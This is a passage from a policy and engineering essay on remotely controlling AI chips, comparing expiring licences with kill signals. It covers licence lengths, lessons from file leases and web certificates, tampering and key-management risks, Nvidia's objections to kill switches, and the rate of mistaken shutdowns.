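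*WADJET* (2026) authorises jobs one at a time, so it does not deal with licence lengths or lost contact. It uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, to verify a whole job before an accelerator runs it. Because the accelerator needs no changes, a similar design might add licence checks to existing accelerators, but an owner who could connect the accelerator directly would avoid the check.

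A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could enforce licensing, among other rules. A blog post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, gives a second-hand report of a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, but doesn't say whether it included an expiring licence. Ten months later, *Toward a Global Regime* still described flexHEGs as conceptual and not yet available.

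Ansari cites an estimate that chips with secure meters would take four years after development to become widespread enough. In the meantime, chipmakers would keep selling chips without licence checks, and owners could keep using those chips for years.

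## How long a licence should last

Petrie suggests that an expiring licence should last days but doesn't say how many. Simple arithmetic shows the drawbacks of each length. File servers and websites have used expiring permissions for decades, and their records show which lengths people settled on and why.

### How fast a chip stops and how long an outage it survives

L is the licence length and r is the time between renewals. For simplicity, we assume that the chip runs continuously, that each new licence replaces the old one and lasts for the full L, and that a chip that has lost contact renews as soon as contact returns.

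If the authority decides to stop renewing a chip's licence, the chip will stop between L − r and L after the decision. It can run for all of L if it had just renewed, but for only L − r if it was about to renew, because it had already used up r.

If a licence lasts for L and is renewed every r, a chip that loses contact just after a renewal runs for another L, and one that loses contact just before a renewal runs for another L − r. An outage can begin at any time, so the longest outage the chip is certain to survive is L − r.

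Better engineering can't shut off refused chips quickly while keeping lawful chips running through a long outage, because a chip that receives no renewal can't distinguish a refusal from a broken cable. An authority that wants every refused chip off within a day therefore can't promise lawful owners that their chips will survive an outage of more than a day.

Renewing more often helps, up to a point. The example fleet's chips receive a one-day licence once a day, so L − r is zero. When the digger cut the cable at noon, the chips ran for 18 more hours only because they had renewed six hours earlier. A cut at 5:59 a.m. would have stopped them a minute later. If they had renewed their one-day licences every hour, they would have kept running through any outage of up to 23 hours, including the 21-hour repair.

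Renewing a 24-hour licence more often makes stops slower on average. After the authority decides to refuse renewal, a chip runs for an average of 12 more hours if licences are renewed daily, and 23 and a half if they are renewed hourly, because an hourly renewed licence is always nearly new. The worst case is 24 hours either way.

All this assumes that each new licence replaces the old one. In Petrie's embedded design, allowances add up, so the calculation is correct only if the designer caps the total allowance at L.

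### A week or an hour

If a chip renews a seven-day licence every day, it stops six to seven days after the authority refuses to renew it, and a lawful chip keeps running through any outage of up to six days. The cable cut would not have stopped any of the 99,000 known chips. But the 1,000 diverted chips could do up to 168,000 chip-hours of work after the authority refused them. If the authority had to stop all the known chips, they could do up to 16.6 million chip-hours.

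With a one-hour licence that the chip renews every ten minutes, a refused chip stops after 50 to 60 minutes, and the diverted chips can run for at most 1,000 chip-hours. But the cable cut would have stopped the known chips by one o'clock on Monday and kept them off until nine on Tuesday. About 2 million chip-hours would have been lost, nearly seven times the loss with the daily licences. A site that relies on a courier couldn't use such a short licence.

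### What saved licences add

If the owner can save k unused licences for later, a chip that is refused renewal stops between (k + 1)L − r and (k + 1)L after the decision, and a lawful chip survives any outage of up to (k + 1)L − r. If an authority sets L at one hour but lets owners keep 24 spare licences, the licence in effect lasts 25 hours.

A calendar expiry date removes this effect on a chip with a secure clock, because licences signed on the same day for the same length of time all expire together.

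| Licence | A refused chip stops after | Outage a chip always survives | Most work by 1,000 refused chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, renewed daily | 0 to 24 hours | None | 24,000 chip-hours |
| One day, renewed hourly | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours | 24,000 chip-hours |
| Seven days, renewed daily | 6 to 7 days | 6 days | 168,000 chip-hours |
| Seven days, renewed daily, two saved | 20 to 21 days | 20 days | 504,000 chip-hours |
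| One hour, renewed every ten minutes | 50 to 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1,000 chip-hours |
| One hour, renewed every ten minutes, 24 saved | 24 hours 50 minutes to 25 hours | 24 hours 50 minutes | 25,000 chip-hours |

### Leases on files

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) studied a similar trade-off in a network of workstations that fetched files from a shared server. Each workstation kept copies to avoid fetching the same file repeatedly, but a copy went out of date if somebody changed the original. Gray and Cheriton proposed a lease, a promise that for a fixed time the server would not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval.

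When someone wants to change a file, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease expires. The person waiting to change the file is in much the same position as an authority waiting for a chip to stop. Longer leases lengthen the wait, and shorter leases make the workstations contact the server more often.

Gray and Cheriton worked out how many messages the server would have to handle. Suppose N workstations each read a file R times a second, and a lease lasts t seconds. The lease covers the read that requested it and, on average, Rt more, so only one read in 1 + Rt involves the server. Each of those takes a request and a reply, which makes 2NR / (1 + Rt) messages a second. If S workstations share the file and each changes it W times a second, asking for approval of those changes adds NSW messages a second.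 Leases therefore reduce traffic only when t is long enough and 2R is greater than SW, which usually means that people read the file much more often than they change it.

Gray and Cheriton took R, the read rate, from a recording of one workstation rebuilding a large program, which made 0.864 reads a second. At that rate, about one read in ten contacts the server under a ten-second lease. Checking whether copies were current had made up 30% of the server's traffic. With the ten-second lease, the total load was only 4.5% higher than if leases had never expired, and by the same formula a 30-second lease would reduce the total by less than another 3%. They therefore recommended about ten seconds, or 10 to 30 seconds on a slower network.

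Lengthening chip licences also saves less and less signing work as they get longer. If each known chip has 1,000 security blocks, moving from ten-minute to hourly renewal saves the authority about 11.9 billion signatures a day, while moving from daily to weekly renewal saves only 85 million. The signing work is therefore a good reason to avoid very frequent renewal, but it gives little reason to let licences last for weeks.

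The ten-second term doesn't carry over to chip licences, however. Gray and Cheriton assumed that failures were too rare to affect the average, and a workstation whose lease expires can simply request another. A chip whose licence expires during an outage stops working, so the licence's length has to depend mainly on outages. Their evidence was also limited, as they acknowledged, because they had little experience of leases in daily use.

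Some of their practical points are more useful to a chip designer than the number. They shorten the lease by the time it takes to arrive and by an allowance for inaccurate clocks. If a licence takes m to reach a chip after contact returns, the longest outage the chip is sure to survive falls to L − r − m. Over a working network m is a few seconds, but it can be days if a courier delivers the licence.

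Gray and Cheriton also point out that a workstation with a fast clock requests extensions too early, which is harmless, but one with a slow clock keeps using a lease that has expired on the server. A chip whose clock ran 1% slow would get an extra 1.7 hours from a seven-day licence. Gray and Cheriton treated slow clocks as rare accidents, but a chip's owner might slow the clock on purpose.

A server that crashes and loses its record of the leases it has granted needs to have kept only the length of the longest one, because after that much time they must all have expired. An authority that lost its records could likewise wait for the length of the longest licence it had signed, plus the length of any that owners had saved. Every untampered chip it had not since renewed would then have stopped.

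The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, tried both extremes of lease length. In an early version, workstations checked with the server whenever they opened a file, which overloaded the server as the network grew. A later version in effect gave them leases that never expired, and the server told them when a file changed. Much like a kill signal, this failed when the message didn't arrive. A workstation that missed the message could keep using an old file, so it contacted the server every ten minutes to limit how long that could last.

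### Why checking for revoked web certificates gave little protection

A website's certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain web address. Browsers reject certificates from authorities they don't trust. A thief who steals the matching secret key can pose as the website until the certificate expires. In the early 2010s that could take several years, so certificate authorities also had a way to revoke certificates early. The browser used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the certificate authority's server whether the certificate was still good.

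Browsers had to decide what to do when they checked whether a website's certificate had been revoked and got no answer. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, distinguishes "hard-fail", which rejects the certificate, from "soft-fail", which accepts it. Browsers used soft-fail because hotel Wi-Fi often blocks these checks until the guest logs in, and because under hard-fail an attacker could make many websites inaccessible by overloading one certificate authority's server.

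Soft-fail gave little protection. A stolen key is useful only to somebody who can intercept the traffic between a visitor and the website, and that person can usually block the revocation check as well. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to a seat belt that "snaps when you crash", because the check works nearly all the time but not during an attack.

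The server's signed answers stayed valid for days, so some attackers could save a "still good" answer from before the revocation and present it afterwards, without blocking anything.

A chip that checks whether the authority has revoked its permission, and keeps running if it gets no reply, has the same flaw. The flaw is more serious for chips because a chip's owner always controls its connection, whereas an attacker on the web controls only some connections.

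Chrome stopped making most online checks for revoked website certificates and began sending browsers a short list of important revocations with its regular updates. An attacker then had to block every update from the moment of revocation, rather than only the check made during the attack. This helps against a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, but not against the owner of a shielded hall full of chips, who can block messages indefinitely with no extra effort.

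Website owners could also choose hard-fail through an option called Must-Staple. Scott Helme, who writes about web security, recalls that the option was unpopular because it made a site's availability depend on a server that its owner didn't control. Buyers of licensed chips would depend on a server in the same way, and probably wouldn't have a choice.

### How websites came to rely on expiry

The 2014 post predicted that any workable solution would probably involve certificates that last only days, and the web has since moved slowly in that direction. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). It did so mainly for privacy, since each check revealed to it which website someone was visiting, and also to keep its systems simple. It still publishes lists of revoked certificates. Google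 Trust Services postponed the same step until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

At its peak, Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled about 340 billion requests a month. One-hour licences renewed every ten minutes would require about 430 billion signatures a month for the 99,000 known chips, again with 1,000 blocks each. The licences would also be harder to supply. A delivery network answered about nine-tenths of the OCSP requests before they reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, but it could not do the same for licences, because each one has to answer a different nonce.

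The wider industry decided to shorten certificate lifetimes in April 2025, when the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, passed *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Of the 30 certificate authorities that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. *Ballot SC081v3* argues that expiry is "incredibly reliable", while revocation works only if several parties act in time, which they often don't, even where the rules require revocation within 24 hours.

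The CA/Browser Forum's first rules, which took effect in 2012, allowed website certificates to last up to 60 months. The limit was 398 days when the Forum voted to shorten it further. According to the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, it fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

Let's Encrypt is moving faster. It will cut the lifetime of its standard certificates from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 on 16 February 2028, according to *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, from its parent organisation, the Internet Security Research Group.

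Let's Encrypt also offers six-day certificates, which are the closest thing on the web to a dead-man switch. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) reports that they last 160 hours, have been generally available since 15 January 2026, and are not planned to become standard. The original announcement, *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* (Aas, 2025), explained that they would contain no address at which a browser could check for revocation. If someone steals the key, the certificate therefore stays valid until it expires.

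Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says that the vast majority of its website certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt chose that length in 2015 because it was short enough to encourage owners to automate renewal but long enough for those who renewed by hand.

Website software renews certificates early enough to leave a wide margin under the L − r rule. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life. Certbot, a popular renewal program, renews certificates that last less than ten days halfway through their life, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*.

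| Certificate length (L) | Renewed after (r) | Outage a site always survives (L − r) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| 45 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours |

This margin was useful on 8 May 2026, when Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates. According to mysites.guru (2026), a blog for people who run websites, sites with a valid certificate kept working, and an outage of several hours rarely causes a certificate to expire. The six-day certificates would normally have survived such an outage too, but one-hour chip licences would have expired.

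### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The biggest difference between web certificates and chip licences is who enforces the expiry date. A visitor's browser checks a certificate's date, and the visitor has every reason to want an honest check. A licensed chip checks the date inside a machine owned by the person the licence restrains. The Forum's claim that expiry is incredibly reliable depends on browsers enforcing it, so it is weak evidence for a chip whose owner could tamper with it in a laboratory.

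A web certificate authority can rarely stop a site from getting a certificate. It mainly checks that the applicant controls the web address, and an owner it turns away can try another authority. A chip would probably have only one authority, which could therefore block it from getting a licence. An outage at that authority would also leave the chip's owner with no other source of licences.

When a website's certificate expires, the site becomes hard to visit but its server keeps running, whereas a chip whose licence expires stops in the middle of its work. In Petrie's designs a restart also wipes the allowance, so a power cut during an outage can stop the chip long before L − r has passed.

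Web certificates have lasted from days to years, so experience with them gives some support to licences that last about a week and almost none to licences that last an hour. Aas says that owners practically have to automate renewal even for six-day certificates. Automation helps to prevent false stops, but it can also lengthen the delay before chips shut down. If officials approve a list of chips once a week and one-day licences renew automatically from that list, the chips can run for up to eight days after officials stop acting, seven from the list and one from the last licence.

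### Choosing a length

An authority can choose L from two quantities: the longest delay it can accept between refusing a chip and the chip stopping, and the longest outage that lawful chips have to survive. Call these D and O. The steps are:

1. **Set D.** This depends on what a refused chip could do in the meantime. If the danger is a long training run, several days may be acceptable. If it is an AI system attacking hospitals, an hour may be too long.
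2. **Collect outage records.** The useful figure is how long each site went without being able to get a licence, whatever the reason. Records from the network company alone would miss failures at the authority itself.
3. **Choose O.** Surviving every outage on record may be too expensive, so the authority has to decide which ones it will let stop the chips. That depends on what a stopped chip costs its owner.
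4. **Set r and m.** Renewal should be as frequent as the signing work and the most isolated site allow.
5. **Check that a length exists.** L must be at least O + r + m. With k saved licences, (k + 1)L must be no more than D.

Suppose the known data centres lost contact with the authority 200 times in five years. Contact returned within an hour in 180 cases, after one to ten hours in 15, and after ten hours to two days in four. The remaining outage lasted five days. Suppose also that chips renew their licences every six hours, a licence takes an hour to arrive, and owners can't save licences for later.

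If D is three days, a three-day licence keeps the chips running through any outage of up to 65 hours, so only the five-day outage would have stopped them. They would need a licence of at least 127 hours to run through that one too, which is longer than D. If D is 12 hours and the chips renew every hour, they can run through outages of up to ten hours, and five outages would have stopped them.

When no length satisfies both limits, the authority could set up a second route for licences, which shortens O, or accept the occasional false stop. It could also give different chips different lengths, as Gray and Cheriton's server could for different files and workstations. A well-inspected data centre might get a one-week licence, while a buyer in a country with a lot of smuggling might get a one-day licence. Otherwise the authority needs a faster channel, such as a kill signal, for the chips it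 can reach.

Outage records are least reliable for long outages, which matter most. Long outages are rare, so five years of records may not include a single earthquake. A new authority has no records, but it could have chips request licences for a year without enforcing them and see how often the chips would have stopped. It could then start with long licences and shorten them in stages, as the Forum is doing with certificates.

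Petrie's firmware design makes it easy to vary the length of a licence, because each licence contains its own allowance. In the embedded design each licence adds a fixed amount, so the designer should probably make that amount small. An authority can issue seven one-day licences to cover a week, provided each block generates a new nonce after it loads a licence, but it can't divide a week-long licence into days.

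## Protecting commands, licences and keys from tampering

A seven-day licence limits a chip to seven days only if the chip enforces it. An owner may attack the shutdown mechanism to keep running a chip that the authority has decided to stop, and a saboteur may attack it to stop somebody else's chips.

| Attacker's aim | Kill signal | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep a chip running against the authority's wishes** | Keep the command from reaching the chip | Forge a licence, make the chip undercount its use, or alter its circuits |
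| **Stop somebody else's chips** | Forge a stop command | Block renewals until the licences run out |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner ultimately controls what information reaches a chip, and concludes that a time-limited licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. That conclusion is hard to dispute if the authority wants to restrain the owner.

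Sabotage is easier with licences than with stop commands. Forging a stop command requires the authority's secret key, but a saboteur can block new licences by cutting a cable or overloading the server that issues them. To shut the chips down, the saboteur must keep this up for longer than the chips are sure to run without a new licence, so longer licences protect lawful owners against sabotage as well as accidents.

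Tamper-resistant circuits also matter much more for licences than for kill signals, because an owner who can defeat a kill signal by filtering network traffic has no reason to open the chip.

### Ways to run a chip without a valid licence

The licence itself is probably the hardest thing to attack. A forger would need the authority's secret key or a way to break the signature scheme. A powerful quantum computer might be able to break the scheme. Petrie (2025) suggests using different schemes for different security blocks on the same chip, so that breaking one leaves the others working. For blocks that rely on a long stored secret instead of cryptography, Petrie calculates that an attacker might know half of the secret after five years of monthly licences. Forging the next licence, which would last a month, would then take about 34 million guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second.

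Firmware is easier to attack because it is complicated and often has flaws. Secure boot and rollback protection block unsigned and older versions, but Petrie warned in 2024 that if the chipmaker signs a flawed version, an owner can stay on it indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each licence state the oldest firmware version it will work with, so that owners have to update to keep their chips running. A kill signal gives the authority no similar way to make owners update. The version requirement fails if the flaw lets an owner skip the licence check, because the chip would ignore the new licence too.

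An attacker with physical access can also make a check give the wrong answer by disturbing the chip's power supply or hitting the chip with a laser. Designers can make the chip repeat important checks, vary when it performs them, and cancel its remaining allowance if it senses a disturbance.

An owner might make the usage meter read too low instead of attacking the check. Comparing several meters can expose this, but Petrie's 2024 paper adds that a mismatch must carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the licence. Otherwise the owner could keep trying.

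The most expensive attack is to alter the chip's circuits with laboratory tools. Petrie argues that most of the common tools for this are too coarse for the tiny features of the newest AI chips. The designer can also place the licence circuit right beside the logic it controls, so that a slip of the tool ruins the chip. An attacker might instead write programs that use only unguarded parts of the chip, so an auditor would have to check that every path through the chip passes through several security blocks.

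### What thousands of security blocks add

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to compromise a computer system. Petrie argues that thousands of independent blocks reverse this advantage, because an attacker must defeat every block without damaging the chip.

An attacker who can safely disable one block 99 times out of 100 has about a one in 23,000 chance of safely disabling all 1,000 blocks on a chip (0.99^1,000). The protection is slight against a very skilled attacker, because someone who succeeds 9,999 times out of 10,000 would safely disable every block on about 90% of chips.

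The calculation also assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. A flaw in a design that all the blocks share, or a stolen signing key, would defeat them all at once. Using several types of block reduces the risk from a shared flaw. Ansari also notes that blocks spread across the chip have no single protective boundary around them. The enclosed processor of a flexHEG is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. A chip could have both, at extra cost.

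Physical attacks have to be repeated on each chip, so thieves with the example fleet's 1,000 diverted chips would have to do the laboratory work 1,000 times. A firmware flaw might unlock all of them for little more than the cost of unlocking one. Petrie therefore prioritises stopping attacks that are cheap to repeat across many chips.

The main attacker Petrie imagines is a secret project with $1 billion and 10,000 chips to unlock, so it could spend $100,000 on each chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled into China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, so the project could spend two or three times the price of its chips on unlocking them. Most smugglers would give up long before spending that much, though a group that can't buy chips legally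 might not.

Petrie and Aarne propose roughly this standard, under which bypassing the mechanism should cost most attackers more than they gain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise presents firmware locks as an imperfect way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. A government that openly seizes chips is a harder case. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, but don't know the cost per chip.

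### Detecting tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. Seals and cameras can provide this evidence, and data centres usually have cameras already. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI chips, and draws a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

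Tamper-evident seals make sense for the 99,000 chips in known data centres, but they don't help with the 1,000 diverted chips, because nobody will be there to see a broken seal.

A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a break-in and responds to it. One type surrounds the chip with a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts it. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the top physical-security rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but researchers have broken an older IBM device.

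Those products protect cryptographic processors, and adapting the technique to AI chips would be difficult. A recent Nvidia chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without leaving a way in for tools. O'Gara and colleagues expect that this may take substantial work. Technicians also couldn't open a sealed enclosure to replace a failed part, so putting many chips in one enclosure would make each failure more expensive.

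Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip could regularly send an "all OK" message, and that investigators could visit any chip that stops sending it. The chip would keep running after contact was lost.

### Whether tampering should destroy the chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, sets a much stricter requirement. There must be no workable way to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The reason given is that punishment may be useless if a violation has already caused a catastrophe.

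A chip could destroy itself by sending a surge of voltage through its circuits, by permanently changing thousands of tiny built-in switches, or by igniting a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures. The memo also covers loss of power to the enclosure, since an attacker could wait for the battery to die. One option is a circuit that needs power to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that losing power destroys the chip.

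This is a dead-man switch that cannot be reversed once triggered. If an ordinary licence expires during a long power cut, the chip stops only until somebody renews the licence. With this option, a power cut that outlasted the batteries would destroy every chip at the site, and a few months in a warehouse might do the same.

If the detector on one chip in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, 99 chips in the known data centres would be affected. If each chip locked itself for a day until an inspector cleared it, the owners would lose 2,376 chip-hours. If each chip destroyed itself halfway through a five-year life, they would lose about 2.2 million chip-hours, and replacing the chips would cost roughly $3.5 million to $5 million at the smuggling estimate's prices. An earthquake or a batch of faulty sensors could also set off many detectors at once.

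Petrie and colleagues softened the requirement in April 2025. In their version, the enclosure always erases the chip's secret keys when it detects tampering, but destroying the chip is optional. They also keep the tamper detector separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, someone who took over that processor might be able to destroy a whole fleet of chips.

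Erasing data is a weaker response. A chip might not start without its erased firmware, but Petrie and Aarne point out that attackers with one copy of the firmware could revive all their chips, and a single dishonest employee could leak it. The choice of response therefore depends on whether anyone can inspect the chip. In a known data centre, locking the chip until an inspector arrives seems clearly better. For chips sold to places where inspectors can't go, destruction may be the only response that lasts, and buyers would have to accept the risk that a false alarm destroys their chips.

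### Stolen keys

A person who stole the key for a kill signal could stop every chip that received a forged command. The owners would notice immediately. The authority could limit the damage by keeping a separate key for "resume" orders, but the thief could keep stopping the chips until the chips received a new key.

A person who copied a licence key could keep any number of stolen chips running. The key's theft might go unnoticed for months, because lawful chips would keep working normally. The thief couldn't use the key to stop other people's chips without also blocking their renewals.

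In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker can replace a stolen licence key by releasing new firmware with a different public key, but the thief's own chips would keep the old firmware and still accept the stolen key. In the embedded design, the public key can never change, so a stolen licence key works for as long as the chips do. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips its own key. If the example fleet had ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock at most 10,000 chips.

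The authority also has to worry about the chipmaker's firmware-signing key. Anyone who stole it, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could produce genuine-looking firmware with no licence check or kill signal.

### Lost keys

An authority that loses its only kill-signal key has time to install a new one, because the chips keep running. If it loses its only licence key, every lawful chip stops when its licences run out.

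In the firmware design, the chipmaker could rescue the chips with an update, provided that the update could still be installed on a halted chip. In the embedded design, nobody could rescue them, and the 99,000 known chips would be scrap, at a cost of roughly $3.5 billion to $5 billion. Losing the key is therefore much worse under licensing than under a kill signal.

Petrie recommends backing up keys, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Requiring several parties to sign together can reduce the risks of both theft and loss, but only if the authority carefully chooses how many parties hold keys and how many must sign. Petrie suggested in 2024 that a licence might need signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. Suppose that each regulator has independent 1% chances each year of having its key stolen and of losing it.

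| Who must sign | Chance a year that a thief can sign | Chance a year that the authority can't |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 1% | 1% |
| All three of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft, but carries about a 14% chance over five years of losing the ability to sign. An authority with a kill signal might accept that risk, but with permanently wired licence keys, losing the ability to sign would mean losing the whole fleet. A licensing authority should therefore probably never make any one party's signature essential.

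Petrie and colleagues also propose a "baseline ruleset" that would leave a chip with a limited set of permitted uses after its licence expired. If the limit were 1% of normal performance, as in RAND's scheme, the 99,000 chips would still do the work of 990. But nobody could force owners to fix a flaw in the baseline, so an attacker who found one could keep exploiting it.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

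Keys and enclosures protect a mechanism from outsiders. Many buyers are more worried about whoever is supposed to control it.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

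A few days later, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, the company lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its chips, and warns that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. O'Gara and colleagues partly support this, warning that existing security parts would become bigger targets if they also enforced rules on chips.

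Nvidia raised the single-point-of-failure objection only against kill switches, but it applies more strongly to licences. With a kill signal, the single point of failure is the stop key, which somebody has to steal or misuse to do harm. With licences, it is the authority's ability to keep signing, which an accident could interrupt. Thousands of security blocks make a licence harder to avoid, but they all depend on the authority, and Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop lawful users. Shared signing keys address the objection better than adding blocks does.

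Nvidia cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but let the US government obtain the keys and listen in, and argues that this backdoor undermined users' trust. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published the chip's best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip failed partly because the people it was meant to control could get around it, and this is also the main technical danger for licences.

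The comparison is weaker in other respects, because the Clipper chip existed to give the government access to private messages, whereas a kill signal or a licence only needs to control whether a chip runs. Buyers would still need evidence that the circuit did nothing else. To provide it, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips.

Nvidia also objects to control without the owner's consent. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The objection applies to both designs, but a licence is hard to hide, while a kill signal leaves no trace until someone sends it. A chipmaker's denial therefore can't fully settle suspicions like China's about the H20.

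### What supporters of chip controls reply

The most direct reply to Nvidia comes from CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require companies to check that advanced chips remain where they are authorised to be. The group agrees with Nvidia that chips shouldn't have kill switches, and says the bill forbids them. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms such as a kill switch. That wouldn't stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily or a later law from requiring one.

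CAIS Action Fund also explains why checking a chip's location differs from the Clipper chip. The check needs only a software update, can't read the user's data, and would run openly under the control of companies. Petrie's firmware licence would also need only a software update, but the embedded design would need more. Neither could read the user's data if the chips worked as described. It is much harder to claim that a licence or a kill signal would run openly under companies' control, because the authority must be able to overrule the owner.

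Other supporters argue that a control can be useful without being perfect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares hardware controls to door locks, which don't prevent every burglary. This fairly answers the objection that attackers will eventually break a licence, but not Nvidia's concern that the wrong person will control a mechanism that works. The paper also acknowledges that excessive controls could cause false alarms and push users towards chips without such controls.

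Limiting the authority's power is a better reply to that concern. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), several states should have to approve any change to the rules, and chips should perhaps always allow a minimum amount of computing. Enforcement should also apply only to specialised AI chips, not to personal devices. That would exclude games consoles, which are on Nvidia's list, but a hospital that used data-centre chips to analyse scans would still depend on the authority.

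These limits suit licences better than kill signals. An authority could require several countries to approve a refusal to renew, because a licence gives them days to decide. Requiring the same approval for an emergency stop would remove much of the speed that makes a kill signal useful.

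## How often working chips will be stopped by mistake

Any circuit that can stop a chip can also stop one by mistake, so each safeguard against tampering adds a way for a lawful chip to fail. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for factories and refineries calculate both how likely a shutdown is to fail when needed and how often the system will trip for no reason. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that the international standard for these systems requires designers to state the highest rate of false trips they will accept, but gives no formula for calculating the rate. Petrie sets no such limit for the 2025 security-block design, so an authority would have to choose one.

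### What can stop a working chip

Some false stops come from broken parts, and others from working parts that receive a bad instruction. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a fire detector, which may wrongly register sunlight as fire or correctly detect a welder's flame. A signed stop order sent to the wrong chips is like the welder's flame, because the chips are working correctly when they check the order and obey it. A better circuit wouldn't prevent this kind of stop.

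| What goes wrong | Design | Chips that may stop together |
|---|---|---|
| **An official names the wrong chips** | Kill signal | Every chip in the order |
| **A test order reaches working chips** | Kill signal | Every chip in the test |
| **The renewal server fails** | Licence | Every chip whose licence runs out before the repair |
| **A key or certificate expires** | Licence | Every chip that depends on it |
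| **A chip's clock jumps forward** | Licence with an expiry date | One chip, or all chips that take the time from the same source |
| **Firmware has a bug** | Either | Every chip with that version |
| **A security block breaks** | Licence | One chip |

A failed renewal server usually gives some warning, because chips that renew well before their licences expire keep running while engineers repair it. A mistaken kill signal stops working chips without warning. The authority can reduce this risk by using harmless status requests for its daily checks and sending real stop orders only to a few chips set aside for testing. It still needs some real tests, because a chip that answers a status request might fail to halt.

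If the key for signing stop orders expires, the chips keep running and the authority may not notice that it can no longer stop them, but if a licence key expires, the chips stop. A designer can prevent such a stop by giving the chip's copy of the key no expiry date, but the servers and networks that deliver licences also use certificates, which people forget to renew.

### Outages from expired and withdrawn certificates

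At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in the Ericsson software that the British mobile network O2 used to manage its customers' connections, and the software stopped working. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* gives a figure of about 32 million British subscribers, which includes customers of companies that resell O2's service.

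Ericsson had built the certificate into the software, and nobody had told O2 that this was a risk. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps beforehand. A chip owner could likewise prepare for an outage but could not inspect the authority's software for forgotten expiry dates.

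The same expiry affected people in more than 11 countries, according to *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018). Separate companies had outages at the same time because they had bought the same software.

A much smaller failure early in 2026 caused a six-hour outage of an Australian parliamentary service that tracks Senate business. iTnews' *Errant security certificate behind six-hour Senate web service outage* (2026) reports that the certificate was in the name of a former employee, with a provider the department didn't normally use. Staff had to find the cause, prove they owned the certificate and renew it elsewhere.

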